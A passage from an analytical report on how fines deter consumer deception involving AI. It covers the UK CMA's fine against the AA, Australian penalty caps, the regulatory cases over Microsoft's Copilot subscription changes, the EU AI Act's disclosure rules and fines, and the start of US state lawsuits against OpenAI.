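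Higher maximum fines do not deter offenders who cannot pay the existing ones, and Nagin's research gives little reason to expect that lengthening already long sentences would deter many more. Harsher penalties for using AI are easier to justify if AI makes fraud harder to detect, because a lower chance of detection calls for a larger penalty. That reasoning would apply to a cloned voice that fools a bank, but hardly to a fraudster who has a chatbot correct the spelling in his emails. The 2024 bill would have covered both, because it applied to any fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence".

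The QUIET Act, another bill before Congress in May 2026, targets cases like Kramer's more precisely. It would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human, and would double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC fined Kramer $2,000 a call, about a seventh of the maximum it could have imposed, so doubling that maximum probably wouldn't have changed his fine.

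## Fines in the United Kingdom and Australia

The FCC cannot make Kramer pay until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. In Britain, by contrast, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able since 6 April 2025 to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. Before then it had to go to court. A company can appeal, but if it neither appeals nor pays, the CMA can recover the fine as an ordinary debt, with interest.

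The CMA can also make the rest of a company's group liable for the fine. It did this in its first case, so the group could not have avoided the fine by moving assets out of the subsidiary that broke the law.

### The fine against the AA

That first case, in April 2026, was against the AA, a motoring company that runs the AA and BSM driving schools. It did not involve AI, but the CMA would use the same method to fine a company over a misleading chatbot or a false claim about an AI product.

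Learners who booked lessons on the schools' websites had to pay a £3 booking fee with each purchase. A returning customer might see a price of £34 for an hour's lesson and pay £37 at checkout. For most of the period, new customers did not learn of the fee until the payment page, after they had chosen their lessons and entered their details. This practice, known as drip pricing, is illegal in the UK if the buyer cannot avoid the charge. Customers paid about £800,000 in these fees between April and December 2025.

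In its *Final Infringement Notice* (2026), the CMA rated the harm as moderate and the AA's culpability as high, a combination that gives a starting point for the fine between 15% and 22.5% of UK turnover. The CMA chose 15% and used the turnover of the whole AA group, £1.45 billion, although driving lessons made up only a small part of it.

| Step | Change | Amount | Break-even probability at that amount |
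|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% of £1.45 billion | £217.5 million | 0.35% |
| Deterrence | None needed | £217.5 million | 0.35% |
| Cooperation | 5% off | £206.6 million | 0.37% |
| Proportionality | About 97% off | £7 million | 9.8% |
| Settlement | 40% off | £4.2 million | 15.3% |

The CMA could not have imposed £206.6 million in any case, because the legal maximum of 10% of turnover was about £145 million on the turnover it used. For a company that does nearly all its business in Britain, a starting point of 15% or more will always produce a fine above the maximum, so the early steps cannot determine what such a company pays.

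The proportionality step, in which the CMA considers whether the total is reasonable, determines the final fine. The CMA gave several reasons for cutting the AA's fine by 97%. Driving lessons brought in little of the group's revenue, the conduct that the CMA could punish had lasted less than a year, and £206.6 million was far more than the AA could have gained. The AA was also refunding customers, had cooperated and had quickly corrected its websites. The CMA added that fines would probably be lower in the early years of the new regime, because it can punish only what companies have done since April 2025.

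Of the CMA's reasons for cutting the fine, comparing it with the gain makes sense, but refunds, like any repayment of gains, are a weak reason to reduce a punishment. Cooperation had already earned the company 5% off, and settling was about to earn it another 40%. The CMA asked whether the fine was large enough to deter when it stood at £217.5 million, before the cut. When making the cut, it said the final figure must still deter, but it did not list the chance of being caught among its reasons, and without knowing that chance nobody can tell whether £7 million is enough.

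The law firm Macfarlanes expects the proportionality step to decide many future fines, particularly for large companies that break the law in only one part of their business. Its paper *The price isn't right* calls the earlier steps "somewhat academic" for such companies and notes how much discretion this leaves the CMA. A company trying to predict its fine will therefore learn more from the AA's £4.2 million penalty than from the published percentages.

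### Whether hiding the fee paid

Announcing the fine, CMA chief executive Sarah Cardell said that with the new powers "it will never pay to break the law". The AA case is a good test of that claim because the CMA also published the amount of redress, just over £760,000. This is a little less than customers paid, since the AA had already refunded some of them.

If the AA's gain was the £760,000, getting caught cost it £4.2 million plus the £760,000, or £4.96 million. The break-even probability of being caught is £760,000 ÷ £4.96 million, or about 15%. A company in the AA's position that put its chance of being caught at 10% would have expected to gain £760,000 and lose £496,000. With a fine of £206.6 million, hiding the fee would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 0.37%, or about one in 270.

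The refund is only a rough measure of the gain. Many learners would have booked anyway if the website had shown them £37 from the start, so hiding the fee earned the AA nothing extra from them. But a learner who would otherwise have chosen another school was worth more than £3 to the AA, because the AA also earns money from its instructors' franchise fees. Neither the fine nor the refunds would cover any fees it hid before April 2025.

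The chance of being caught is very unlikely to have been above 15%. About eight of the CMA's investigations so far concern hidden or incomplete prices. If those eight were 15% of the offenders, there would be only about 53 offenders in the country. In 2023 the government found that 46% of online businesses added at least one fee during the purchase, though some of those fees may have been for optional extras. The fine needed to deter the AA would have been £14.4 million at a 5% chance of being caught, and about £75 million at 1%. The CMA was therefore right that £206.6 million was excessive, but it probably reduced the fine too much.

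The settlement discount alone raised the break-even probability from 9.8% to 15.3%. In return, the CMA finished the case in five months and the AA gave up its right to appeal. For the smaller fine to deter companies as well as the full one, the agency would have to use the time saved to catch at least 56% more of them. It can't do that if the staff who would have fought the appeal have no other cases to investigate.

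The chance of being caught hiding fees may already be rising. According to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026), the CMA uses AI agents that go through websites as a customer would and record what they see, and these led to some of its first cases. This method works well for hidden fees because every visitor sees much the same pages, and two screenshots can prove the breach. A chatbot that misleads one customer in 50 would be much harder to catch this way.

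### What the method means for companies that use AI

Suppose a chain of gyms has a turnover of £50 million, all of it in Britain, and gains £180,000 because its chatbot wrongly tells members that they cannot cancel. A starting point of 15% of turnover would be £7.5 million, which the legal maximum would reduce to £5 million. If the CMA then cut the fine to about five and a half times the refunds, the same multiple as the AA's, the fine would be roughly £1 million. The chain's break-even probability would again be about 15%.

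Arguing that the chatbot's answers were an honest mistake may not help the chain much. The CMA can rate a company's culpability as high without finding that it meant to break the law. It gave the AA that rating because the CMA had published guidance against drip pricing two days before the new regime began. The CMA has since published guidance on AI agents too. In November 2026, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) repeated that ordinary consumer law applies to such products.

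### The record so far

By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the agency's head of consumer protection, reports that since April the CMA had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. The seven cases produced six fines because the CMA had investigated the AA's two schools separately. None of the seven cases was about AI.

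| Company | Conduct | Fine | Redress | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Hidden booking fee | £4.2 million | £760,000 | 15% |
| StubHub | Hidden delivery and service fees | £889,200 | About £500,000 | 36% |
| Marks Electrical | Charging for extras customers had not chosen | £720,000 | Refunds ordered | – |
| Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, together | Various pricing practices | Over £6 million | Over £440,000 | 7% |
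| **All seven cases** | | **Over £11.8 million** | **Over £2.3 million** | **16%** |

These probabilities again treat the redress as the gain. StubHub's redress is an estimate from about 50,000 refunds averaging £10. If that estimate is right, a ticket seller that expected to be caught one time in three would still have gained slightly on average. The figure for the last three companies may be too low, because some of their conduct involved sales countdowns. A shop with a false countdown gains from purchases customers would not otherwise have made, and refunds may reflect little of that gain.

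Every company in the table settled, so no court has yet reviewed how the CMA calculates a fine. A case against the ticket site viagogo may lead to the first such review. On 19 November 2026 the CMA (2026) announced a provisional finding that viagogo had added compulsory charges late in the purchase. Viagogo was the first company to reach that stage without seeking a settlement. The company can now inspect the evidence, respond and attend a hearing before a panel of three, at least two of whom have not worked on the investigation. If the panel rules against it, viagogo can appeal to a court.

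The CMA also fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for failing to answer a formal request for information for about three months, despite seven attempts to get a reply. According to *Lessons from the first year of the new consumer enforcement regime*, a review by the law firm Ashurst, the company had decided the messages were a scam and blocked the CMA's email addresses. It argued that even the hand-delivered letter looked fraudulent because its envelope was unprofessional.

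The law lets the CMA fine a company up to 1% of annual turnover for failing to answer, and up to 10% for deceiving its customers. A company with something serious to hide could therefore pay less by staying silent than by answering honestly, if silence ended the matter. Silence didn't end the matter for Euro Car Parks, which is now under investigation. The CMA can also add daily penalties while a company stays silent, but it chose not to in this case.

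### Fake reviews and advisory letters

The CMA opened five investigations into reviews in March 2026, all of them still open in October. TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* describes what each company is suspected of:

- Autotrader, which lists cars for sale, may have left out one-star reviews and excluded them from its ratings.
- Feefo moderated those reviews for Autotrader.
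- Dignity, a funeral company, may have asked its staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria.
- Just Eat's rating system may have inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers.
- Pasta Evangelists may have offered customers discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing it.

The CMA has made no finding against any of them. None of the suspicions concerns reviews written by AI, but TLT, a law firm, points out that the rules also cover AI-generated summaries of reviews. A shop would break the rules if its summary played down complaints in the reviews.

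British law is stricter than the American review rule in that it makes the websites that publish reviews responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. A&O Shearman's *CMA targets fake online reviews in expanding consumer enforcement programme* warns that hiring another firm to moderate reviews is no defence. In Britain, taking 100 days to delete fake reviews, as Amazon did, could itself be a breach, so the company best placed to stop fake reviews faces the threat of a fine.

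Before it opened these cases, the CMA tried persuasion. It published guidance, gave businesses three months to adapt and then checked more than 100 websites. In July 2025 it sent advisory letters to 54 companies that seemed to be breaking the new rules. About 90% of them made changes.

No British fine has changed the behaviour of as many companies as cheaply as the CMA's letters, and Becker's model can explain why a letter works. For example, a company might earn £50,000 a year by hiding bad reviews and think it has a 1% chance of a £1 million fine. Its expected penalty is £10,000, so it carries on. After receiving a letter, the company knows that the CMA has looked at its website and may look again. If it now thinks the chance of a fine is 30%, its expected penalty rises to £300,000. The letter has this effect without changing the size of the fine or making anyone pay it, but it would achieve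 little if there were no fine.

The 90% figure shows that companies will correct an omission when a regulator points it out and the correction costs little. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up a profitable deception. The letters were mainly about whether a company had a policy on reviews on its website. Writing a policy costs very little and need not reduce sales, whereas a company that publishes its one-star reviews may lose customers. Some companies may also have been about to make the change anyway, since the rules were only three months old. The CMA could measure the letters' effect by sending them to a random half of the offending companies it identifies and checking all the websites again later.

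Warnings can weaken deterrence if companies come to expect one before every fine. A company could then deceive its customers until a warning letter arrived, stop, and keep the profit. In the AA case, the CMA avoided this problem by treating its published guidance as sufficient warning. Letters are most useful when a company doesn't know it is making a mistake, which may well be the case when its chatbot gives wrong answers about cancelling.

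### Australia's limit of three times the gain

Australian law links the maximum penalty to what the company gained. For each breach of consumer law by a company, a court can impose up to the greatest of these amounts, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions*:

- A$100 million
- three times the benefit from the breach, if the court can work out the benefit
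- 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach, if it cannot

Until September 2018, Australia's maximum penalty was A$1.1 million, so a company could gain A$5 million from a single breach, pay the maximum and keep A$3.9 million. That year parliament raised the fixed maximum to A$10 million and added an alternative maximum of three times the company's gain. The head of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the law, wanted companies to stop seeing penalties as "the cost of doing business", according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Consumer law penalties ramping up to deter breaches* (2018). The fixed maximum later rose to A$50 million. Ashurst reports that it doubled to A$100 million on 28 March 2026 because the government thought the existing maximum was too low to deter breaches.

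A fine of three times the gain deters a company only if the company is fairly likely to be caught. If the gain is G and the probability of detection is *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × 3G, which exceeds G only if *p* is more than one in three. If the company must also repay the gain, it loses 4G when caught, so *p* need only be more than one in four.

For smaller deceptions the multiple does not matter, because A$100 million is more than three times any gain below about A$33.3 million.

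| Gain | Maximum penalty for one breach | Break-even probability, penalty only | Break-even probability, penalty plus repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1 million | A$100 million | 1% | 1% |
| A$10 million | A$100 million | 10% | 9.1% |
| A$33.3 million | A$100 million | 33.3% | 25% |
| A$100 million | A$300 million | 33.3% | 25% |
| A$1 billion | A$3 billion | 33.3% | 25% |

The law is therefore weakest against the most profitable deceptions. These figures also assume the maximum penalty. If a court imposed half the maximum on a company that gained A$100 million and had to repay it, the break-even probability would rise from 25% to 40%. But a court may find several breaches in one scheme. If it found three, fined the company three times the gain for each and ordered repayment, the company would lose ten times what it gained, and the break-even probability would fall to 10%. A company is unlikely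 to face that full total, because courts try not to punish the same conduct twice.

The turnover limit can give companies an odd incentive to prove how much they gained from a breach. Suppose a company with a turnover of A$1 billion during the breach gained A$40 million from it. If nobody can establish the gain, the maximum is A$300 million. If the company proves the gain, the maximum falls to A$120 million. A company accused of exaggerating what its AI can do might therefore have good reason to help the court work out how many customers the claim attracted, which is otherwise very difficult to discover.

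Britain's limit has the opposite weakness, because it is high for big companies, whatever they gained, but low for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of £1 million that makes £200,000 by lying about its AI tutor can be fined at most £300,000. Even if it also has to refund its customers, lying is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is at least 40%. An Australian court could in theory fine the same start-up A$100 million, but the company would go bankrupt before paying that much.

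### Microsoft's Copilot subscriptions

Regulators in both countries have taken action against Microsoft over the way it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. They are concerned with how Microsoft told customers about the change and their options. Neither accuses it of exaggerating what Copilot can do, so the cases are only partly about AI.

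The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that the company misled about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. When Microsoft added Copilot, the annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. In two emails and a blog post, Microsoft allegedly gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. They could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they found out about it only if they began to cancel. The ACCC says Microsoft hid the plan deliberately.

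Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. It admitted that it had not been clear enough about its plans, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. Customers had to switch to the Classic plan to get the refund, and those who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The AA, by contrast, had to refund its customers automatically. When customers have to act to get a refund, the company keeps the money of those who miss the email.

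Microsoft has since filed a defence, the latest reported step in the case. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, reports that Microsoft admits or does not dispute some of the basic facts, including the price increases. The court has not yet decided whether Microsoft broke the law.

The possible penalty depends on how many subscribers would have chosen the Classic plan. If all 2.7 million had paid between A$40 and A$50 extra for a year, Microsoft would have taken A$108 million to A$135 million more. But some had a use for Copilot and would have paid for it anyway. If a third would have chosen the Classic plan, at an average saving of A$45, the benefit was A$40.5 million and the maximum for one breach is three times that, A$121.5 million. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) notes that the increase in the fixed limit does not apply to earlier conduct, so the limit in this case is the older A$50 million.

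That maximum, plus redress, would have made the alleged deception unprofitable if Microsoft had expected at least a one-in-four chance of being caught. The chance may well have been that high, because Microsoft sent the same messages to millions of people, and anyone who started to cancel could see the option those messages had left out. Reports from consumers were critical in alerting the ACCC, which also read discussions on Reddit.

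The CMA opened its own investigation in July 2026. It is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading and whether customers had the key facts about the plans and their prices (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). It has made no finding and plans to give an update by the end of 2026.

Microsoft's annual revenue is more than $250 billion, so the British maximum of 10% is over $25 billion. The AA's fine suggests that the CMA would impose far less. If it again set the fine at about five and a half times the redress, Microsoft's size would make almost no difference to the break-even probability. Microsoft began adding Copilot to British subscriptions in January 2025, three months before the CMA gained the power to fine, so the CMA cannot fine Microsoft for anything it did in those months.

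Microsoft changed its subscriptions in the same way around the world, which may have increased its risk of being caught, because once customers in one country have found a hidden option, regulators elsewhere can quickly check for it. If both countries fine Microsoft, the total will be closer to the amount needed for deterrence than either fine alone, but only if each regulator bases its fine on Microsoft's gain in its own country and does not reduce it because Microsoft has already paid the other.

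## The EU's AI Act

Regulators in Britain and Australia punish companies that have misled their customers, and EU countries can do the same under the general European ban on misleading consumers. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, adds rules specific to AI. Some of these rules require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine or that a video is synthetic, and a company that doesn't can be fined even if nobody was fooled.

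### The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques

Article 5 of the Act prohibits certain uses of AI. Its first ban covers subliminal techniques and, as quoted by Inside Privacy, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied to both providers and deployers since 2 February 2025.

The ban covers much less than ordinary deception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which explains the European Commission's guidelines, an authority has to establish all of the following:

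- A company sold, supplied or used an AI system.
- The system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique was meant to distort people's behaviour, or had that effect, so that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

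The authority does not have to show that anyone intended the deception, which makes a case like that of the gym's chatbot easier to prove. But each member the chatbot misleads loses only a few months' fees. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected and their vulnerability count, but the effect on individuals should also be significant, so the ban probably would not cover the gym. It probably would cover a chatbot that persuaded pensioners to hand over their savings, which could also fall under a related ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation.

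The guidelines also exempt a generative AI system that misleads people by making things up, if its provider has warned them that it might. A short disclaimer under the chat window could therefore exempt much accidental deception from Article 5. General EU consumer law is easier to use against the gym, because an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision.

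### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 contains the disclosure duties. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the consolidated text, divides them between providers and deployers.

| Duty | Who owes it | In force since | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Standard editing |
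| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them biometrically | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Some police uses |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | A lighter duty for art and satire |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | A person has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility |

The later date for marking comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave providers of existing systems four more months to add the marks. (The same amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applicants, to December 2027 or later.)

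If Steve Kramer had made his fake Biden calls in an EU country after these dates, the maker of the voice-cloning software would have had to put a machine-readable mark in the recording. Kramer, who was working as a political consultant, would have had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The hidden mark would not have met his duty, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The labelling duty applies to deployers, who include people who regularly make money from creating deepfakes but not those who make one for purely personal reasons.

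The duties do much less about fake reviews. A written review is not a deepfake, which must be an image, a recording or a video, and a hotel review is hardly a matter of public interest. A hotel owner who has a language model write two hundred reviews therefore seems to have no duty to label them. The model's provider must mark its output, but only as robustly as is technically feasible, and a mark that survives editing is hard to hide in a short text. EU consumer law bans fake reviews separately.

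A chatbot's provider has the duty to disclose, and the provider need not be the company that built it. If a gym buys a finished chatbot and uses it under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider. If the gym has a chatbot developed and puts it into service under its own name, the gym is the provider. Because the Act specifies the responsible party in advance, disputes over blame should be less common.

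### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets maximum fines that depend on the breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives the amended text:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a practice banned by Article 5
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaking Article 50 and most other duties
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

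The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one (broadly, fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million). The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to about €150 million, except for breaches of Article 5.

| Company | Turnover | Maximum for a missing label | Maximum for a banned practice |
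|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €1 million | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Medium-sized company | €40 million | €1.2 million | €2.8 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €35 million |
| Larger company | €200 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| Multinational | €20 billion | €600 million | €1.4 billion |

Suppose the start-up in the first row passes its AI tutor off as a human teacher and earns an extra €200,000 a year because parents pay more for a human. The most it can be fined for failing to disclose the AI is €30,000, which leaves it €170,000 ahead even if detection is certain. If an authority could prove a breach of Article 5 and imposed the maximum fine of €70,000, the start-up would still be €130,000 ahead. More generally, if a small company gains more than 3% of a year's turnover by hiding its AI, the gain exceeds the largest single fine it can face under Article 50.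 Consumer law might still make the start-up refund the parents, and an authority can order it to disclose the AI, which would end the profit.

Without the gentler rule, a start-up with €1 million in turnover could face a €15 million fine for forgetting a notice. But the limit the EU chose can be lower than the gain from the violation. The EU could have set a limit that took the gain into account, as Australia does in large cases.

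Suppose the multinational in the last row is an airline whose chatbot poses as human staff, and that this saves the airline €10 million because fewer customers insist on phoning. With the maximum fine of €600 million, the break-even probability is 1.7%. An authority is unlikely to impose that much. If it cut the fine by 97% on grounds of proportionality, as the British regulator did for the AA, the airline would pay €18 million and the break-even probability would rise to 56%.

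When setting a fine, authorities must consider what the company gained, how many people it affected, whether it acted deliberately and whether it reported the breach itself. The Act doesn't list the chance of escaping detection as a factor, but it requires authorities to weigh all relevant circumstances and fines to be "dissuasive". An authority could probably justify dividing the gain by the probability of detection, as Becker's model suggests, when fining a large company, but a small company's fine would soon reach the Act's maximum.

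### The Commission's own powers

The Commission has a separate power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots and other products run on. The limit is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, and the breach must be intentional or negligent. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power took effect on 2 August 2026.

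These fines mainly apply to breaches of a developer's duties on documentation, copyright and safety. They also apply if a developer gives the Commission misleading information, but not if its model misleads a customer. The lower cap for small companies covers only fines under Article 99, so a small model developer could in theory owe €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises some finished products. It alone can act when one company or corporate group made both the model and the product, as with a chatbot sold by its model's developer, or when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. A national authority that suspects such a product of breaking the rules has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

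For these products, the amendments give the AI Office two useful powers beyond the ordinary fine. It can charge the company the full cost of an investigation that finds a breach, much as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. The daily penalty grows until the company complies, so carrying on gets more expensive even when the deception earns enough to cover a one-off fine.

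### Why a missing label is easier to punish

To punish the gym for deceiving its members, an agency has to catch the chatbot giving a false answer and then show that the answer mattered. It is easier to punish a provider for not disclosing that its chatbot is a machine, because an official can check by opening the chat window. One visit is usually enough, since a chatbot with no notice lacks it in every conversation, and no customer has to notice or complain.

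This could raise the detection probability far above the 0.27% estimated earlier for an overstretched agency. Suppose a country has 10,000 chatbots that deal with customers, and one official checks 30 a day for 220 days. The official would check 6,600, or 66%. If the authority still brought a case against 30% of the offenders it found and won 90% of those cases, the detection probability would be about 18%. The authority could not bring cases at that rate if thousands of companies broke the rule, but it could send most of them a letter first, as the British regulator did over reviews.

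Anyone may complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Competitors may be a more useful source of complaints than customers. If a tutoring company loses business to "Anna" because it admits that its own tutor is an AI, it has a strong incentive to test Anna and report the result.

Punishing harm afterwards may also suit autonomous AI badly. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulators usually assume a company can foresee and control what happens in its business. A company that uses an AI agent often can't, partly because it may not know about weaknesses that the model's developer has found. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk, and that regulation should also cover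 companies further up the supply chain. Microsoft helped fund the research, though the conclusion seems to go against the interests of large AI suppliers.

### What labels cannot do

Companies that would never have deceived anyone also pay to comply with the duty. If 50,000 of them each spent €2,000 on notices, marks and records, the total would be €100 million. Companies can reduce their legal uncertainty by signing the Commission's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Those that do not sign have to show their compliance another way and may receive more requests for information, which is a bigger burden for a firm without a legal department.

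A fraudster who clones a voice to empty bank accounts will not disclose that it is artificial. He already risks prison for fraud, so a fine for the missing label adds very little deterrence. A missing label is easier to prove than fraud, but prosecutors must find him first, which is usually the hard part. He can also run a model on his own computer and try to remove the marks that identify its output as AI-generated.

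If nearly all honest synthetic videos carry a label, people may start to assume that a video without one is real, which could leave people deceived by unlabelled fakes worse off than if there were no labels. This is a guess about how viewers will react, and Article 50 has applied for too short a time to test it. Cautious companies may also label everything, including photographs with slightly improved colours, until people stop reading the labels. The exception for standard editing is meant to prevent some of this excess labelling.

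An AI label also doesn't prevent most deception. The gym's chatbot can announce that it is an AI and then falsely tell a member that she can't cancel before December. DoNotPay told everyone that its lawyer was a robot, but deceived them about how well it worked.

The duty therefore works best where a company gains little by breaking it. A small business that saves €2,000 by neglecting to add a notice has a break-even probability of 6.7% if it can be fined €30,000. At a detection probability of 18%, it would do better to add the notice. The start-up causing the harm earns €200,000 from parents who believe in Anna, so it would do better to leave the notice out.

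### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that already check whether products sold in the EU are legal, enforce most of Article 50 and Article 5. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate them. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks their progress, this was the position on 17 June 2026:

| Status of the main national authorities | Countries |
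|---|---|
| Both required authorities designated | 9 |
| A draft law, an announcement or only one authority | 12 |
| No authority designated | 6 |

Some large countries were among those running late. Germany's government had approved a draft law, but parliament had not yet passed it, and France also had only a proposal. Austria and Belgium had not designated anyone.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, considers that governments have met their duty to name their authorities. Its much larger count of around 2,000 presumably includes the many existing inspectorates for particular products and sectors. Even single countries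 can be hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as ready since August 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report a year later in the Danish newspaper B.T., says the country still had no designated national supervisor.

In a country with no working authority, the expected penalty is zero, however large the maximum fine. A company that sells across the EU can still be fined in countries that have one, so the lack of an authority matters most for businesses that serve one national market, such as gyms and tutoring firms.

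The Commission is short of people too. Its unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission's first known step was to send more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright around the beginning of September (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). In November, the detailed procedure for AI Office cases against finished products was still a draft (Future of Life Institute, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

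By early December 2026 no authority appeared to have announced a fine under the Act, although fines for breaking Article 5 had been possible since August 2025.

### What privacy fines suggest

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a guide to how the AI Act may be enforced. It has applied since May 2018 and, like the AI Act, relies on national authorities. Its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used the GDPR against two chatbots. Both cases were about personal data, but they included failures to tell users properly how their data was handled.

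The first chatbot was Replika, an AI companion made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did nothing effective to keep children out. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no valid legal basis for using the data, an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. More than two years after the order, the Garante still found flaws in the age checks Luka had since introduced.

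The second was ChatGPT. In December 2024 the Garante fined its developer, OpenAI, €15 million over the data used to train ChatGPT, poor information for users, a data breach not reported to the Garante, and missing age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the period. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

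Both fines were below €20 million, the maximum even for a company with almost no turnover. The percentage of turnover, which produces the large figures in headlines, therefore made no difference to either fine.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's comparison implies that the fine was a strong deterrent. If everything OpenAI earned in Italy had come from the breach, the break-even probability would have been only about 5%. But Italian revenue is a poor measure of the gain, because OpenAI also earns money in other countries from a model trained on Italians' data. The chance that a court will annul a fine also weakens its deterrent effect. If courts annulled one such fine in three, a company facing a €15 million penalty would pay €10 million on average, before legal costs.

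The Garante changed OpenAI's behaviour long before it fined the company. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Within about a month the company had added clearer information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training and a question about age, and the service returned, 20 months before the fine.

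Research on the GDPR also suggests that companies pay attention to what regulators scrutinise. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. Many of these suppliers collect visitors' data, so using fewer of them is a rough sign of caution. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators scrutinised most.

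The study measures the effect of the whole law, and the largest fines came after the period it covers, so it can't show what any particular fine achieved. The websites may also have gone back to their old suppliers because those suppliers had changed their practices. Still, Becker's model would predict this pattern if companies first feared a very large penalty and then decided it was less likely. Compliance with Article 50 could also fade if companies add their notices in 2026 and nobody checks them in 2027.

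Authorities under the AI Act can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market. For the start-up with the tutor called Anna, withdrawal is a far greater threat than €30,000, because the start-up would lose its whole business. Pupils who knew what the tutor was and found it useful would also lose it, so an authority would have good reason to demand a notice first and order withdrawal only if the company refused.

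## State lawsuits and penalty caps for the largest AI companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a known address, public advertisements and investors who value it at more than $850 billion, so a state that sues it can easily find it and expect it to be able to pay. The size of the penalty matters more, and it depends heavily on which law the state uses. Under their general consumer laws, most states can fine a company for a first deception, which the FTC usually cannot. They can multiply the fine by the number of violations, and the total may reach billions of dollars. Two newer laws written for the largest AI developers allow only $1 million to $3 million per violation.

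### What the states allege

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceiving the public with:

- the statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and others describing safety as core to the company's mission
- advertisements that show ChatGPT doing complex work, such as running a 2,000-acre farm, without mentioning that it can be wrong
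- claims of adequate safety testing, when OpenAI had allegedly undermined safety in pursuit of profit
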